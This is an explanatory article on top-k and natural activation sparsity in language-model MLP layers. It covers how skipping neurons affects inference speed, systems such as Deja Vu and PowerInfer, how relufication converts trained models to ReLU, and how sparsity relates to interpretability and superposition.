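# Top-k activation sparsity in language model MLPs: inference speed, capability costs and interpretability

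## How an MLP layer works and what skipping neurons saves

Large language models are neural networks called transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which processes each token separately through a wide hidden layer. The MLP layer is also called a feed-forward layer or FFN. According to Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, MLP layers account for over two-thirds of the parameters and over 80% of the arithmetic in larger models.

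The hidden layer consists of thousands of neurons, many of which contribute little or nothing for any given token. Activation sparsity is the share of neurons whose output is zero for a token, so at 92% sparsity, 8% are active. Some models become sparse on their own during training. In others, engineers impose sparsity, for instance with top-k, which keeps only the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. A neuron with an output of zero adds nothing to the result, so the computer can skip it and the model may run faster. The model may also perform worse if the dropped neurons mattered. Sparsity also interests interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a model computes by looking inside it, because a layer with a few hundred active neurons might be easier to understand than one with fourteen thousand.

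### The layer, neuron by neuron

The MLP layer of the original transformer has two weight matrices with a simple function between them. Write x for the token's vector, with d numbers, and m for the number of neurons, often four times d. Leaving out the constant terms that some models add, the output is

y = W₂ f(W₁x)

The first matrix, W₁, turns d numbers into m numbers. The activation function f acts on each of the m numbers separately, and W₂ turns the results back into d numbers, which the model adds to the token's vector.

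It helps to split this up by neuron. Neuron i has one row of W₁, call it kᵢ, and one column of W₂, call it vᵢ. The dot product kᵢ·x is the neuron's pre-activation, and applying f to it gives the activation aᵢ. The layer's output is then a sum over neurons:

y = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value. The key is used to measure how well the input matches some pattern, and the value is what the neuron adds to the output when it does. To test whether people could recognize these patterns, they sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer and asked graduate students to look for regularities in the 25 pieces of training text that activated each neuron most. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, which suggests that a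 single neuron can represent more than one thing. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about TV shows.

Skipping neurons saves work because when aᵢ is zero, its term drops out of the sum and the computer doesn't need vᵢ. In the model Geva and colleagues studied, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active for a typical input.

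Most recent models use a gated MLP, which has three matrices: gate (G), up (U) and down (D).

y = D( f(Gx) ⊙ Ux )

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication of two vectors. Each neuron now has two keys, row gᵢ of G and row uᵢ of U, and its activation is f(gᵢ·x) · (uᵢ·x). If the gate factor f(gᵢ·x) is zero, the activation is zero regardless of the up projection.

The design took hold after Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared several versions at equal size, cutting the number of neurons in the gated layers by a third to offset their extra matrix. On held-out text, the plain ReLU layer reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) of 1.677. The gated layer reached 1.645 with ReLU and 1.636 with the smooth SiLU function, a combination known as SwiGLU. Roughly three-quarters of the improvement therefore came with the gate. The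 remaining 0.009 came with the smooth function and is about as large as the variation Shazeer saw between repeated shorter runs. Shazeer had no explanation for the results and credited "divine benevolence". Model families including PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen nevertheless adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

### Why only ReLU gives exact zeros

Three activation functions matter here:

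- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z
- SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), also known as Swish

ReLU turns every negative pre-activation z into exactly zero. GELU and SiLU instead multiply z by a factor strictly between 0 and 1, so their output is zero only if z is, although the factor becomes tiny when z is very negative. At z = −1, ReLU gives 0, GELU about −0.159 and SiLU about −0.269. At z = −3, GELU gives about −0.004, while SiLU still gives −0.142. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, describe GELU as weighting its input by magnitude rather than gating it by sign as ReLU does.

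A computer can save time by skipping a ReLU neuron with a negative pre-activation and still get exactly the same result. Skipping a SiLU neuron whose output is −0.142 changes the result slightly. A model may skip thousands of such neurons across dozens of layers, and only measurement can show whether the combined effect is noticeable.

### Top-k and thresholding

If a layer does not produce zeros on its own, we can set some of its activations to zero. Suppose it has six neurons and produces the activations in the top row below.

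| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0, −0.2, 0.6, 1.4, −1.1, 0.1 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 3.0, 0, 0, 1.4, 0, 0 |
| Hard thresholding at 1.0 | 3.0, 0, 0, 1.4, −1.1, 0 |
| Soft thresholding at 1.0 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0.4, 0, 0 |

Top-k keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero. Hard thresholding sets every activation below a cutoff to zero. The version in the table compares absolute values, so −1.1 survives, because a large negative activation changes the output as much as a large positive one. (Top-k can also use absolute values, and with k = 3 it would then keep the same three neurons.) *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines soft thresholding as subtracting the cutoff from every number and replacing negative results with zero. This shrinks the surviving activations but avoids a jump at the cutoff. With a cutoff of 1, when an activation rises from 0.99 to 1.01,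 the result goes from 0 to 1.01 under hard thresholding but only from 0 to 0.01 under soft thresholding. ReLU is soft thresholding with a cutoff of zero.

Top-k fixes the number of active neurons, while thresholding lets it vary from token to token. If the next token produced the same six numbers at half the size, top-k would pick the same two neurons, but the cutoff of 1.0 would leave only one. A fixed count is convenient for hardware because it makes the memory and work needed for each token predictable. But top-k has to compare all the neurons in the layer before it can drop any, while a cutoff only requires checking each neuron once.

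### What a skipped neuron saves

A language model generates a response in two stages. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. During decoding, it produces the response one token at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the network.

When a model decodes for a single user, each weight matrix multiplies just one vector. *LazyWeights* (2026) counts two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, so the processor performs one operation for each byte it loads. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives the example of an ordinary CPU that can do about a trillion operations per second but load only about 50 billion bytes. It would need to perform 20 operations per byte to use its full computing speed. GPUs, which run most large models, have the same mismatch between computing speed and loading speed.

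The arithmetic units therefore spend most of their time waiting for weights. Such a computation is memory-bound, whereas one limited by arithmetic is compute-bound. The time per token is roughly the number of bytes to load divided by the memory bandwidth. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates from this that a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights cannot exceed a few tens of tokens per second for a single user, even on the fastest GPU memory. Prefill is less memory-bound because it uses each loaded weight for every token of the prompt. Batching many users' tokens together makes decoding less memory-bound too.

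Skipping a neuron during decoding mainly avoids loading its weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, each gated MLP has d = 4,096 and 14,336 neurons. Each of its three matrices holds 58.7 million weights, or 117 MB at 16 bits, for a total of 352 MB. One neuron accounts for about 25 KB of that.

The catch is that the computer has to find out which neurons are active. The straightforward way is to compute the gate in full, which means loading all of G. Only then can the program go through the neurons with a nonzero gate, load the matching row of U and column of D for each, and add up their contributions. The traffic for one token then looks like this:

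| Sparsity | Gate | Up and down | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 117 MB | 235 MB | 352 MB | none |
| 50% | 117 MB | 117 MB | 235 MB | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 117 MB | 23 MB | 141 MB | 2.5 times |
| 99% | 117 MB | 2 MB | 120 MB | 2.9 times |

If sparsity is a fraction s, the reduction factor is 3 / (3 − 2s). It cannot exceed 3, because the model still loads the whole gate matrix, which is a third of the weights. For the two-matrix MLP, the factor is 2 / (2 − s) and the limit is 2. Exceeding these limits requires a predictor, a small computation that runs before the model loads the first matrix and estimates which neurons will be active.

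Skipping MLP neurons doesn't reduce the memory traffic from the rest of the model, so the overall gain is smaller still. According to *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026), the MLP accounts for about 407 of the 470 MB in each block of Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with an unusually wide MLP. At 50% sparsity, with the gate computed in full, the block's memory traffic falls by a factor of 1.4. Higher sparsity could raise that factor to at most about 2.4, because the gate weights and the non-MLP weights must still be read.

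Decoding time does not always fall in proportion to the bytes read. Chen measured decoding for a single user on four GPUs and compared the results with the time predicted from bytes and bandwidth alone. The slow L4 came close, reaching 81% of its theoretical bandwidth. The much faster H100 reached only 27%, taking 14.8 milliseconds per token instead of the predicted 3.9. Part of the gap is the time the CPU needs to start each of the many small GPU programs, called kernels, that make up one pass through the network. If the other 10.9 milliseconds stayed the same, halving the bytes would save only about 2 of the 14.8 milliseconds.

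Chen's tests of compressed weights similarly show that reducing weight traffic may not speed up inference much. On the L4, storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 should cut weight traffic about fourfold, but one common software library cut the time per token only from 62.3 milliseconds to 59.4. Another, with kernels tuned for that type of card, cut it to 17.4. Sparsity depends on good kernels at least as much, because the GPU has to fetch scattered pieces of a matrix, which is less efficient than reading one long block.

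### One top-k layer on the clock

Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026), in *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*, timed the simplest possible case in October 2026: one two-matrix MLP layer processing one vector. The dense version used ReLU and both matrices in full. The top-k version computed all pre-activations, picked the k largest and multiplied only the matching part of the second matrix. The first matrix stayed dense in both versions, since top-k needs every pre-activation. They used ordinary PyTorch code without special kernels, and these are some of their times on an RTX 6000 Ada GPU, in microseconds:

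| d | Neurons | Dense | Top-k, 10% active | Top-k, 3% active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 25 | 41 (0.60×) | 33 (0.75×) |
| 2,048 | 8,192 | 54 | 92 (0.59×) | 86 (0.63×) |
| 2,048 | 32,768 | 326 | 232 (1.40×) | 208 (1.57×) |
| 4,096 | 16,384 | 314 | 245 (1.28×) | 222 (1.42×) |
| 4,096 | 65,536 | 1,228 | 842 (1.46×) | 690 (1.78×) |

Top-k is slower than the dense computation for small layers but 1.28 to 1.78 times faster for large ones. Multiplication by the second matrix alone ran up to 7.1 times faster, but most of that gain is lost in the full layer because the first matrix is still dense. The row with d = 4,096 and 16,384 neurons is closest to a real model of moderate size. The expected speedup there, based on byte counts, is 1.8 to 1.9 times, but the plain implementation achieved 1.28 to 1.42 times.

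Asghari and colleagues attribute the small-layer slowdown to the time spent picking the k largest activations. That is surely part of the cause, but their setup may also understate how much skipping neurons would save in small layers inside a full model. The dense layer with 8,192 neurons holds 67 MB of weights, and the GPU processed it in 54 microseconds. That works out to over 1.2 terabytes per second, more than the 960 gigabytes per second this card's main memory can deliver. Timing the same layer hundreds of times in a row probably left its weights in the chip's cache, where loading is fast and skipping saves little. In a full model, dozens of other layers would push those weights out of the cache between tokens.

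The same paper trained small transformers, of at most 101 million parameters, with top-k in place of ReLU. With 10% of neurons active, they predicted text about as well as the ReLU versions. With 3% active, perplexity rose by up to 4.6%, and the increase was mostly smaller in wider layers. At the smallest size, the ReLU baselines already had only 6% to 13% of their neurons active, so a 10% cap was only a mild restriction.

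### Neurons with more than one meaning

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one recognisable concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a neuron as polysemantic only if changing its activation also changes the model's behaviour for each of those concepts. Polysemantic neurons are common in language models, and they are the main reason why one can't work out what a model is doing by labelling its neurons one by one.

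The best-known explanation is superposition: a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, by spreading each concept over several neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed it in a tiny network that had to squeeze five features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it fitted in four. At 90% it fitted in all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The overlap has a price, because one active feature looks like a faint trace of the others, but rare features seldom turn up together and so the price is low. ("Sparse" in that paper describes how rarely a feature occurs in the data. It does not refer to the share of inactive neurons.)

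Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. They cite Lecomte and colleagues, who found polysemantic neurons even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

A layer with few active neurons might be easier to interpret, partly because there are fewer neurons to account for. At 92% sparsity, a layer with 14,336 neurons has about 1,150 active at each token. Training may also help. If a model can use only k neurons per token, a concept that occupies many of them leaves fewer for other concepts, so training may push towards giving a concept a neuron of its own. Barez and colleagues list such constraints among the ways to design a model against superposition. Sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool, already rely on a similar constraint. They are separate networks that re-describe a model's activations using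 a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these units are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons, but how much easier is disputed. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the difference is small.

But limiting how many neurons are active at once does not limit how many concepts a neuron serves over time. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when there are more concepts than neurons, neurons cannot each have a concept to themselves. In the six-neuron layer with two neurons active per token, there are 15 possible pairs. If the model used each pair for a different concept, every neuron would serve five concepts, and seeing one neuron active would only narrow the possible concepts to those five.

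## Natural sparsity in ReLU models and the Deja Vu predictor

A ReLU layer with random weights has about half of its neurons active for any input, because a random pre-activation is as likely to be positive as negative. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) measured how that share changes during training in T5, a Google text model, and ViT, a transformer that classifies images, with nothing in the training objective to discourage active neurons. In T5-Base, which has 3,072 neurons per MLP layer, the active share fell from 50% to about 3% (the paper gives both 2.7% and 3.0%), ranging from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest. In ViT-B/16, it fell to 6.3%. ViT normally uses GELU, so Li and colleagues replaced it with ReLU so that inactive neurons would output exactly zero, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

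Different tokens use different neurons, so these averages don't come from a few neurons that are always on while the rest are useless. Li and colleagues checked this on about 410,000 tokens. In T5's first layer, 93.5% of the neurons were active less than 10% of the time, but every neuron was active at least occasionally. The other layers looked similar.

Larger models were sparser. When Li and colleagues varied only the depth of T5, many middle layers of the 32-layer version had under 1% of their neurons active, a level not seen in any shallower version. When they varied only the number of neurons per layer, wider layers had more active neurons, but these were a smaller share of the layer.

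### Where the zeros come from

The training data affect how sparse a model becomes, but none of three data-based explanations accounts for the sparsity. Li and colleagues tested whether it arises because labels sort the examples into categories, because natural images and text have regular structure, or because a big model has more neurons than it needs to fit a limited dataset. For each explanation, they retrained ViT on data that lacked the supposed cause. With entirely random labels, or with images made of random pixels, every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. They then trained it on an endless supply of random images with random labels, so that it never saw an example twice and could not fit the data. The middle layers became denser, with roughly 10% to 20% of neurons active, but this was still far below the 50% at the start of training.

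Li and colleagues proposed that it comes from the training process itself, and they proved a limited version of this. Take a network whose last layer computes f = a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ, and train it to reduce the squared error ½‖f − y‖² from a target y. For an active neuron i, the derivative of the error with respect to its activation is

(f − y) · vᵢ

At the start of training, the vectors v are random, independent of each other and of the target, and zero on average. Every term in the product therefore averages to zero except aᵢ‖vᵢ‖², which is positive. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it tends to make aᵢ smaller. Intuitively, an untrained neuron adds noise to the output, and the quickest way to reduce the error is to reduce that noise. A similar result holds for cross-entropy, the error measure used to train language models.

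The proof stops working after the first training step, because from then on the vectors v depend on the targets. It also covers only the last layer. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, make both objections and offer an account for deep networks over the whole of training. It rests on flatness, meaning how little the error changes when the weights change slightly. A neuron with a clearly negative pre-activation stays at zero after a small change to its weights, so inactive neurons make the error flatter, and ordinary training is known to favour flat solutions. Peng and colleagues derive an equation of the form

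share of active neurons = flatness measure / (‖MLP input‖² × |gradient|²)

where a lower flatness measure means a flatter solution. An equation like this cannot explain by itself why the share falls. The evidence is their measurement that the denominator grows faster than the numerator during training. They also changed the architecture in ways meant to lower the ratio, and sparsity at inference improved by at least 36% in relative terms. That makes flatness a better-supported explanation than the first-step proof, though Peng and colleagues themselves say that the emergence of sparsity "is still not well understood".

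### Predicting the active neurons: Deja Vu

Skipping the zeros made models only slightly faster at first. Li and colleagues built a version of T5 that kept at most 128 neurons active per layer and skipped the rest when multiplying by the second matrix. This cut the 11-billion-parameter model's decoding time on a TPU, Google's AI chip, by about 10%. The model still multiplied the input by the whole first matrix, W₁. Li and colleagues pointed out that fast approximate search algorithms could find the active neurons, since these are the ones whose rows of W₁ have the largest dot products with the input, but did not test this.

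In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied this sparsity in OPT, a family of ReLU language models from Meta with up to 175 billion parameters. Their contextual sparsity hypothesis was that, for any given input, a small set of MLP neurons and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) produces nearly the same output as the full model, and that the set depends on the input. They ran each input twice to test this. The first pass used the whole model and recorded which neurons and heads had large outputs, and the second used only those. The predictions barely changed even when the second pass left out up to 95% of the neurons and 80% of the heads, or about 85% of the parameters in total.

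Some of this sparsity is the same for every input. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran OPT models on over 20 million tokens and found that many neurons were never active. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons were dead in this way. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and the same layers contained many neurons that responded only to one word and its variants. An engineer could delete the dead neurons permanently, without any prediction. But Liu and colleagues found that removing a fixed set of parameters for all inputs gave a much worse trade-off than choosing which to remove for each input, so dead neurons cannot explain all of the sparsity.

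The two-pass test saves no time, since it runs the full model first. Deja Vu had to identify the active neurons without computing them, and the standard search algorithms were far too slow. One took over 4 milliseconds and another over 10 milliseconds, while the MLP layer they were meant to speed up took 0.2 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues instead trained a small two-layer neural network for each MLP layer, which takes the token's vector and outputs a score for every neuron. To get training data, they ran the original model on 500 pieces of web text and labelled each neuron as active or inactive according to a cutoff. The large model needed no retraining.

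Even a small predictor causes a delay if the MLP layer has to wait for it. Deja Vu avoids most of this delay by running the predictor while the GPU computes the preceding attention layer, so the list of neurons is ready when attention finishes. The predictor uses the vector that enters the attention layer, which is close to the one that will reach the MLP layer because each layer changes the token's vector only slightly. In OPT-175B, the vectors at consecutive layers have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 would mean the same direction. Deja Vu also predicts the next block's attention heads while the GPU computes the MLP layer.

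Deja Vu also needed its own GPU code. Multiplying by part of a matrix usually involves first copying the selected rows into a new matrix, which triples the memory traffic. Liu and colleagues combined selection and multiplication in one kernel and stored each neuron's weights side by side in memory so the GPU could read them together.

On eight A100 GPUs serving one request at a time, with about 75% of the parameters skipped, Deja Vu generated text 1.8 to 2 times faster than FasterTransformer, Nvidia's optimised library, and 4.8 to 6 times faster than the popular Hugging Face implementation. Skipping three-quarters of the parameters does not give a fourfold speedup because it doesn't shorten every part of the work. In the paper's breakdown, a token takes 40 milliseconds: 19 for the MLP layers, 13 for attention and 8 for communication between GPUs and other tasks. Cutting the MLP and attention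 times to a quarter would leave 16 milliseconds, a speedup of 2.5 times, which is reasonably close to what Deja Vu achieved.

Average accuracy on the test tasks did not fall until sparsity passed 75%. When only the MLP layers were sparse, at 85%, perplexity on web text rose from 7.72 to 7.74, and accuracy on Winogrande, a test of common sense, fell from 72.6% to 72.1%. These losses are small, but all the tasks call for a short answer or a choice between options, so they would not reveal errors that build up over a long chain of reasoning. The predictors' own accuracy ranged from over 99% in early layers to around 93% in the last ones. These figures are harder to interpret, because if 95% of neurons are inactive, a predictor that marked every neuron as inactive would be right 95% of the time.

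### Splitting neurons between GPU and CPU: PowerInfer

Deja Vu was designed for models that fit entirely in GPU memory, but on a home computer the model often doesn't fit. A 30-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up about 60 GB, and a high-end consumer card, the RTX 4090, has 24 GB. In this case, llama.cpp runs some layers on the GPU and the rest on the CPU, which then becomes the bottleneck. *PowerInfer* (Song, Mi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the CPU accounted for 98% of the computing time for OPT-30B. Deja Vu's method helps little here, because active neurons stored in CPU memory would still have to be moved to the GPU over a slow connection.

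Song and colleagues noticed that some neurons are active much more often than others. In OPT-30B, 17% of the neurons produced 80% of all activations, and they were largely the same neurons for different kinds of text. PowerInfer permanently stores these "hot" neurons on the GPU and leaves the "cold" ones in CPU memory. It works in two stages:

1. Before use, PowerInfer runs the model on general text and counts how often each neuron is active. An optimisation program then decides where each neuron goes, given the memory and speed of both processors.
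2. During use, predictors like Deja Vu's pick the active neurons for each token. The GPU computes the ones it holds, the CPU computes the others at the same time, and the GPU adds up the results.

The weights never have to move. The predictors for OPT-175B would have taken up 27 GB, more than the card's memory, so Song and colleagues used smaller predictors for sparser layers, where the active neurons are easier to identify. This reduced the predictors to about 7% of the model's size, and they used under 10% of the running time.

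On a computer with an RTX 4090, PowerInfer was on average 7.2 times faster than llama.cpp with 16-bit weights. The largest speedup was 11.7 times, for a ReLU version of Falcon-40B, and most of it came from dividing the work between the CPU and GPU. Skipping neurons, by adding the predictors and sparse kernels to llama.cpp, made Falcon 3.3 times faster. Letting the CPU and GPU work on the same layer raised this to 7.8 times, and placing the hot neurons on the GPU gave the rest. With 4-bit weights, more of each model fitted in GPU memory and the average speedup fell to 2.9 times. Average accuracy across five benchmarks fell by at most about one point for the models tested.

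### What determines how sparse a model becomes

These systems used the sparsity that models already had. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) studied what produces it by training gated models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, some with ReLU and some with SiLU. They could not measure sparsity by counting zeros, because SiLU outputs are rarely exactly zero. Instead, for each token, they skipped the neurons that contributed least to the layer's output, raised the cutoffs until perplexity was 1% worse, and counted the remaining neurons as active. Even with ReLU, many nonzero activations hardly mattered. In the 0.8-billion-parameter model, the active share was 61% lower by this measure than by counting nonzero activations.

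The two functions behaved in opposite ways. With more training data, ReLU models became sparser and SiLU models became denser. If D is the amount of data in billions of tokens, the active shares follow these curves:

- ReLU: exp(−cDᵅ + b) + A₀
- SiLU: A₀ − c/Dᵅ

Here A₀ is the share that the model approaches with unlimited data, and the other constants are fitted separately for each model. For the 0.1-billion-parameter models, the fitted curves give these values:

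| Training tokens | Active with ReLU | Active with SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 7.9% | 37.5% |
| 100 billion | 6.7% | 39.8% |
| Unlimited | 6.1% | 40.9% |

Sparsity also depended on the model's shape. Luo and colleagues varied the ratio of width (the length of the token's vector) to depth (the number of layers) in their smallest ReLU model. Up to a ratio of about 114, narrower and deeper models were sparser. Above it, the active share stayed around 8%. But very narrow, deep models were hard to train and predicted text worse, which limits how much sparsity a developer can gain this way.

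Model size made little difference when the width-to-depth ratio stayed about the same. Between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters, the limit A₀ rose from 6.1% to 7.8% for ReLU and fell from 40.9% to 38.2% for SiLU. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that larger models were sparser. Differences between the experiments probably explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues made T5 deeper without making it wider, which should increase sparsity according to both papers. They also widened the hidden layer alone, whereas Luo and colleagues kept it at 2.5 times the length of the token's vector.

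To test their recipe, Luo and colleagues trained a ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters on nearly 800 billion tokens. Its active share levelled off at 6.5%, and it generated text 4.1 times faster with PowerInfer than with llama.cpp. They concluded that ReLU is the better choice because their ReLU and SiLU models performed about equally well. At 1.2 billion parameters, ReLU scored 60.0 on common sense and 53.2 on reading comprehension, compared with 59.6 and 54.8 for SiLU. These models were too small to do better than chance on harder tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so the comparison gives little evidence about the abilities that developers of large models care about most.

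### Why the approach stalled

By the time these systems appeared, leading open models had moved to gated layers with SiLU or GELU. SwiGLU is still the most common choice, according to *Prox* (2026), and its activations are almost never exactly zero. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) reports that in a model with both squared ReLU (ReLU followed by squaring) and SwiGLU neurons, 85.7% of the squared ReLU activations were zero, compared with about one in 85 million of the SwiGLU activations.

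Many SwiGLU activations are small enough to skip, but far fewer than in a ReLU model. Deja Vu's results already hinted at the problem. On BLOOM, a GELU model, Liu and colleagues used only 30% sparsity in the MLP layers, and they blamed the activation function. PowerInfer's speedups over llama.cpp show what this costs:

| Model | Activation function | Neurons skipped | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | ReLU | 97% | 10.9× |
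| Yi-34B | SwiGLU | 53% | 1.7× |
| LLaMA2-13B | SwiGLU | 43% | 1.5× |

The gap is large even though the last row comes from a slower computer and the SwiGLU figures allow perplexity to worsen by up to 1%.

Developers had a reason to accept it. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU in models of up to 30 billion parameters and finds that SwiGLU's training loss was up to 1% lower, with the gap growing as models got larger. SwiGLU can therefore match squared ReLU's loss in an estimated 15% to 20% less pretraining time, even though each step is slightly slower. Some of this advantage probably comes from the gate rather than from SiLU, since the gate accounted for most of the improvement in Shazeer's experiments. A gated ReLU layer might therefore keep much of the quality and still produce zeros. In PowerInfer's tests, LLaMA2 models with such layers had 70% to 82% of their neurons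 inactive.

The other obstacle was batching, or processing many requests together, as commercial services do. Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025) note in *Polar Sparsity* that Deja Vu's gains were largely limited to one request at a time. Because the method also worked best on older models, it was of little use to these services.

Some models still have natural sparsity. Nvidia uses squared ReLU in its Nemotron models, and *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of the activations in Nemotron-H-8B are zero. To make other models sparse, some researchers converted trained models to ReLU, as in *ProSparse* (2024), and others skipped activations that were small but not necessarily zero. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, found that the activations a predictor would target, which are the product of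 the gate and the up projection, tolerate more sparsity than any others in the MLP layer. Predicting them therefore still has some appeal, even though a predictor has to be trained and makes errors.

Newer predictors try to reduce that overhead or serve other purposes. *SVDP* (2026) describes a predictor for gated ReLU layers that needs a sample of tokens for calibration but no training. Spark Transformer goes further and uses part of the layer's own weights as the predictor. *Fast Forward* (2026) applies prediction to prefill, choosing one set of neurons for a whole block of prompt tokens. *NeuroPrefetcher* (2026) is for models whose weights are kept in storage, where loading is slower still. It replaces the per-layer predictors with a single one, 2.9% of the model's size, that runs once per token. This predictor uses the first layer's activity to predict which of a set of typical activation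 patterns each of the 31 later layers will follow, so the system can start fetching their weights early.

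## Turning trained models into ReLU models: ReLU Strikes Back, ProSparse and TurboSparse

Most developers trained their models with SiLU or GELU, and few would pay for a second training run just for sparsity. Relufication is a cheaper way to make an existing model sparse. It replaces the activation function in every MLP layer with ReLU, then continues training the model on ordinary text. The swap damages the model because the weights had adapted to the small negative outputs that ReLU removes. Further training repairs most of the damage, and benchmarks measure the rest.

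Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) show in *Stochastic activations* how much switching to ReLU without further training can harm a model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model that chose at random between SiLU and ReLU for negative inputs, using SiLU 30% of the time. When they ran it with ReLU alone, its loss on held-out text rose from 2.00 to 2.26. When they also used ReLU alone for the last 5% of training, the loss was 1.99. A version that used SiLU half of the time had a higher loss after the switch, 2.75, but recovered just as well with the same final training.

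### Two stages: ReLU Strikes Back

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, first asked whether ReLU makes models worse at all. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens with four activation functions, all of the form

x / (1 + e^(−βx))

Setting β = 1 gives SiLU, β = 1.7 is close to GELU, and the function approaches ReLU as β grows. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared these three activations and β = 8. The four models performed about equally well, and a higher β gave more sparsity. They say SiLU and GELU sometimes score slightly higher, but argue that training slightly longer with ReLU makes up the difference. At 1.5 billion parameters, Cetin and colleagues found equal loss and slightly better accuracy for SiLU. These are small models, though, and *Training nGPT* found that SwiGLU's advantage over squared ReLU grew with model size.

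Mirzadeh and colleagues then converted existing models in two stages. In stage one, they replaced GELU in Falcon and SiLU in Llama with ReLU and trained on 30 billion tokens of web text. In stage two, they added another ReLU after each normalisation layer, which rescales a token's vector before it enters an attention or MLP layer, and trained on 50 billion tokens. The extra ReLU turns about half of the vector's numbers into zeros, so the computer can skip the matching columns of every matrix that multiplies it. That includes the gate matrix, which a program without a predictor would otherwise have to load in full. OPT already uses ReLU, so it only needed stage two.

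| Model | MLP activation sparsity | Billions of operations per token | Average accuracy on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original | 1% | 6.6 | 66.8 |
| Falcon 7B, stage one | 94% | 4.1 | 65.2 |
| Falcon 7B, stage two | 95% | 2.2 | 64.8 |
| Llama 7B, original | 0% | 6.6 | 68.4 |
| Llama 7B, stage one | 62% | 4.8 | 67.1 |
| Llama 7B, stage two | 65% | 2.9 | 66.4 |
| OPT 6.7B, original | 97% | 4.5 | 59.8 |
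| OPT 6.7B, stage two | 97% | 2.8 | 58.6 |

Falcon and Llama each lost 2.0 points over the two stages and needed less than half the arithmetic. (The individual scores listed for the original Llama average 69.9, not the reported 68.4, probably because one of them is misprinted.) The losses varied by task. Falcon's score on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, fell from 74.5 to 67.6, while its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, stayed at 40.4.

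Using a smaller dense model also reduces computation, and relufication compared well with that alternative. The converted OPT-6.7B scored over two points higher than the trend across OPT sizes predicts for a dense model using the same amount of arithmetic. But Mirzadeh and colleagues counted operations and did not time the converted Falcon and Llama models. The timings by Asghari and colleagues show how much of such a saving can disappear in practice.

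Falcon became much sparser than Llama because more of its pre-activations were already negative. Further training hardly changed their distribution, so an engineer can predict a model's sparsity before converting it. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports something similar for other GELU models. One pass of fine-tuning gave 55% to 74% sparsity, lowered accuracy by less than two points and barely changed the weights. The original training had already pushed many pre-activations far enough below zero for GELU to output almost nothing, and ReLU only set these small outputs to zero.

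Many of Llama's pre-activations were just above zero. To remove these as well, Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed the shifted ReLU, max(0, x − b), which is soft thresholding with a cutoff of b. They set b to 1 because about 95% of Llama's pre-activations lay below that value, and they reported about the same accuracy as with plain ReLU. The shifted ReLU did less well in *ProSparse*, which reports only 69.6% sparsity with it on Llama-2 7B, compared with 66.0% for plain ReLU. However, *ProSparse* used a much smaller shift of 0.1 to get the best benchmark scores.

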